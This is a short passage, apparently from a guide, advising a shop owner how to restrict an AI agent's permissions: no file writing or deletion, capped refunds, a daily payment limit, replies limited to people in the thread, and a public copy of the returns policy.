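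A mixed scheme is the most practical for the shop. The owner can leave file writing and deletion off the agent's list, cap each refund with a rule on arguments, and set the daily limit at the payment service. A small program can restrict replies to the people in the thread. The fifth rule would be hard to enforce, so the owner should first find out whether the agent needs the private files. If it only needs the returns policy, a copy in a public folder would be enough.
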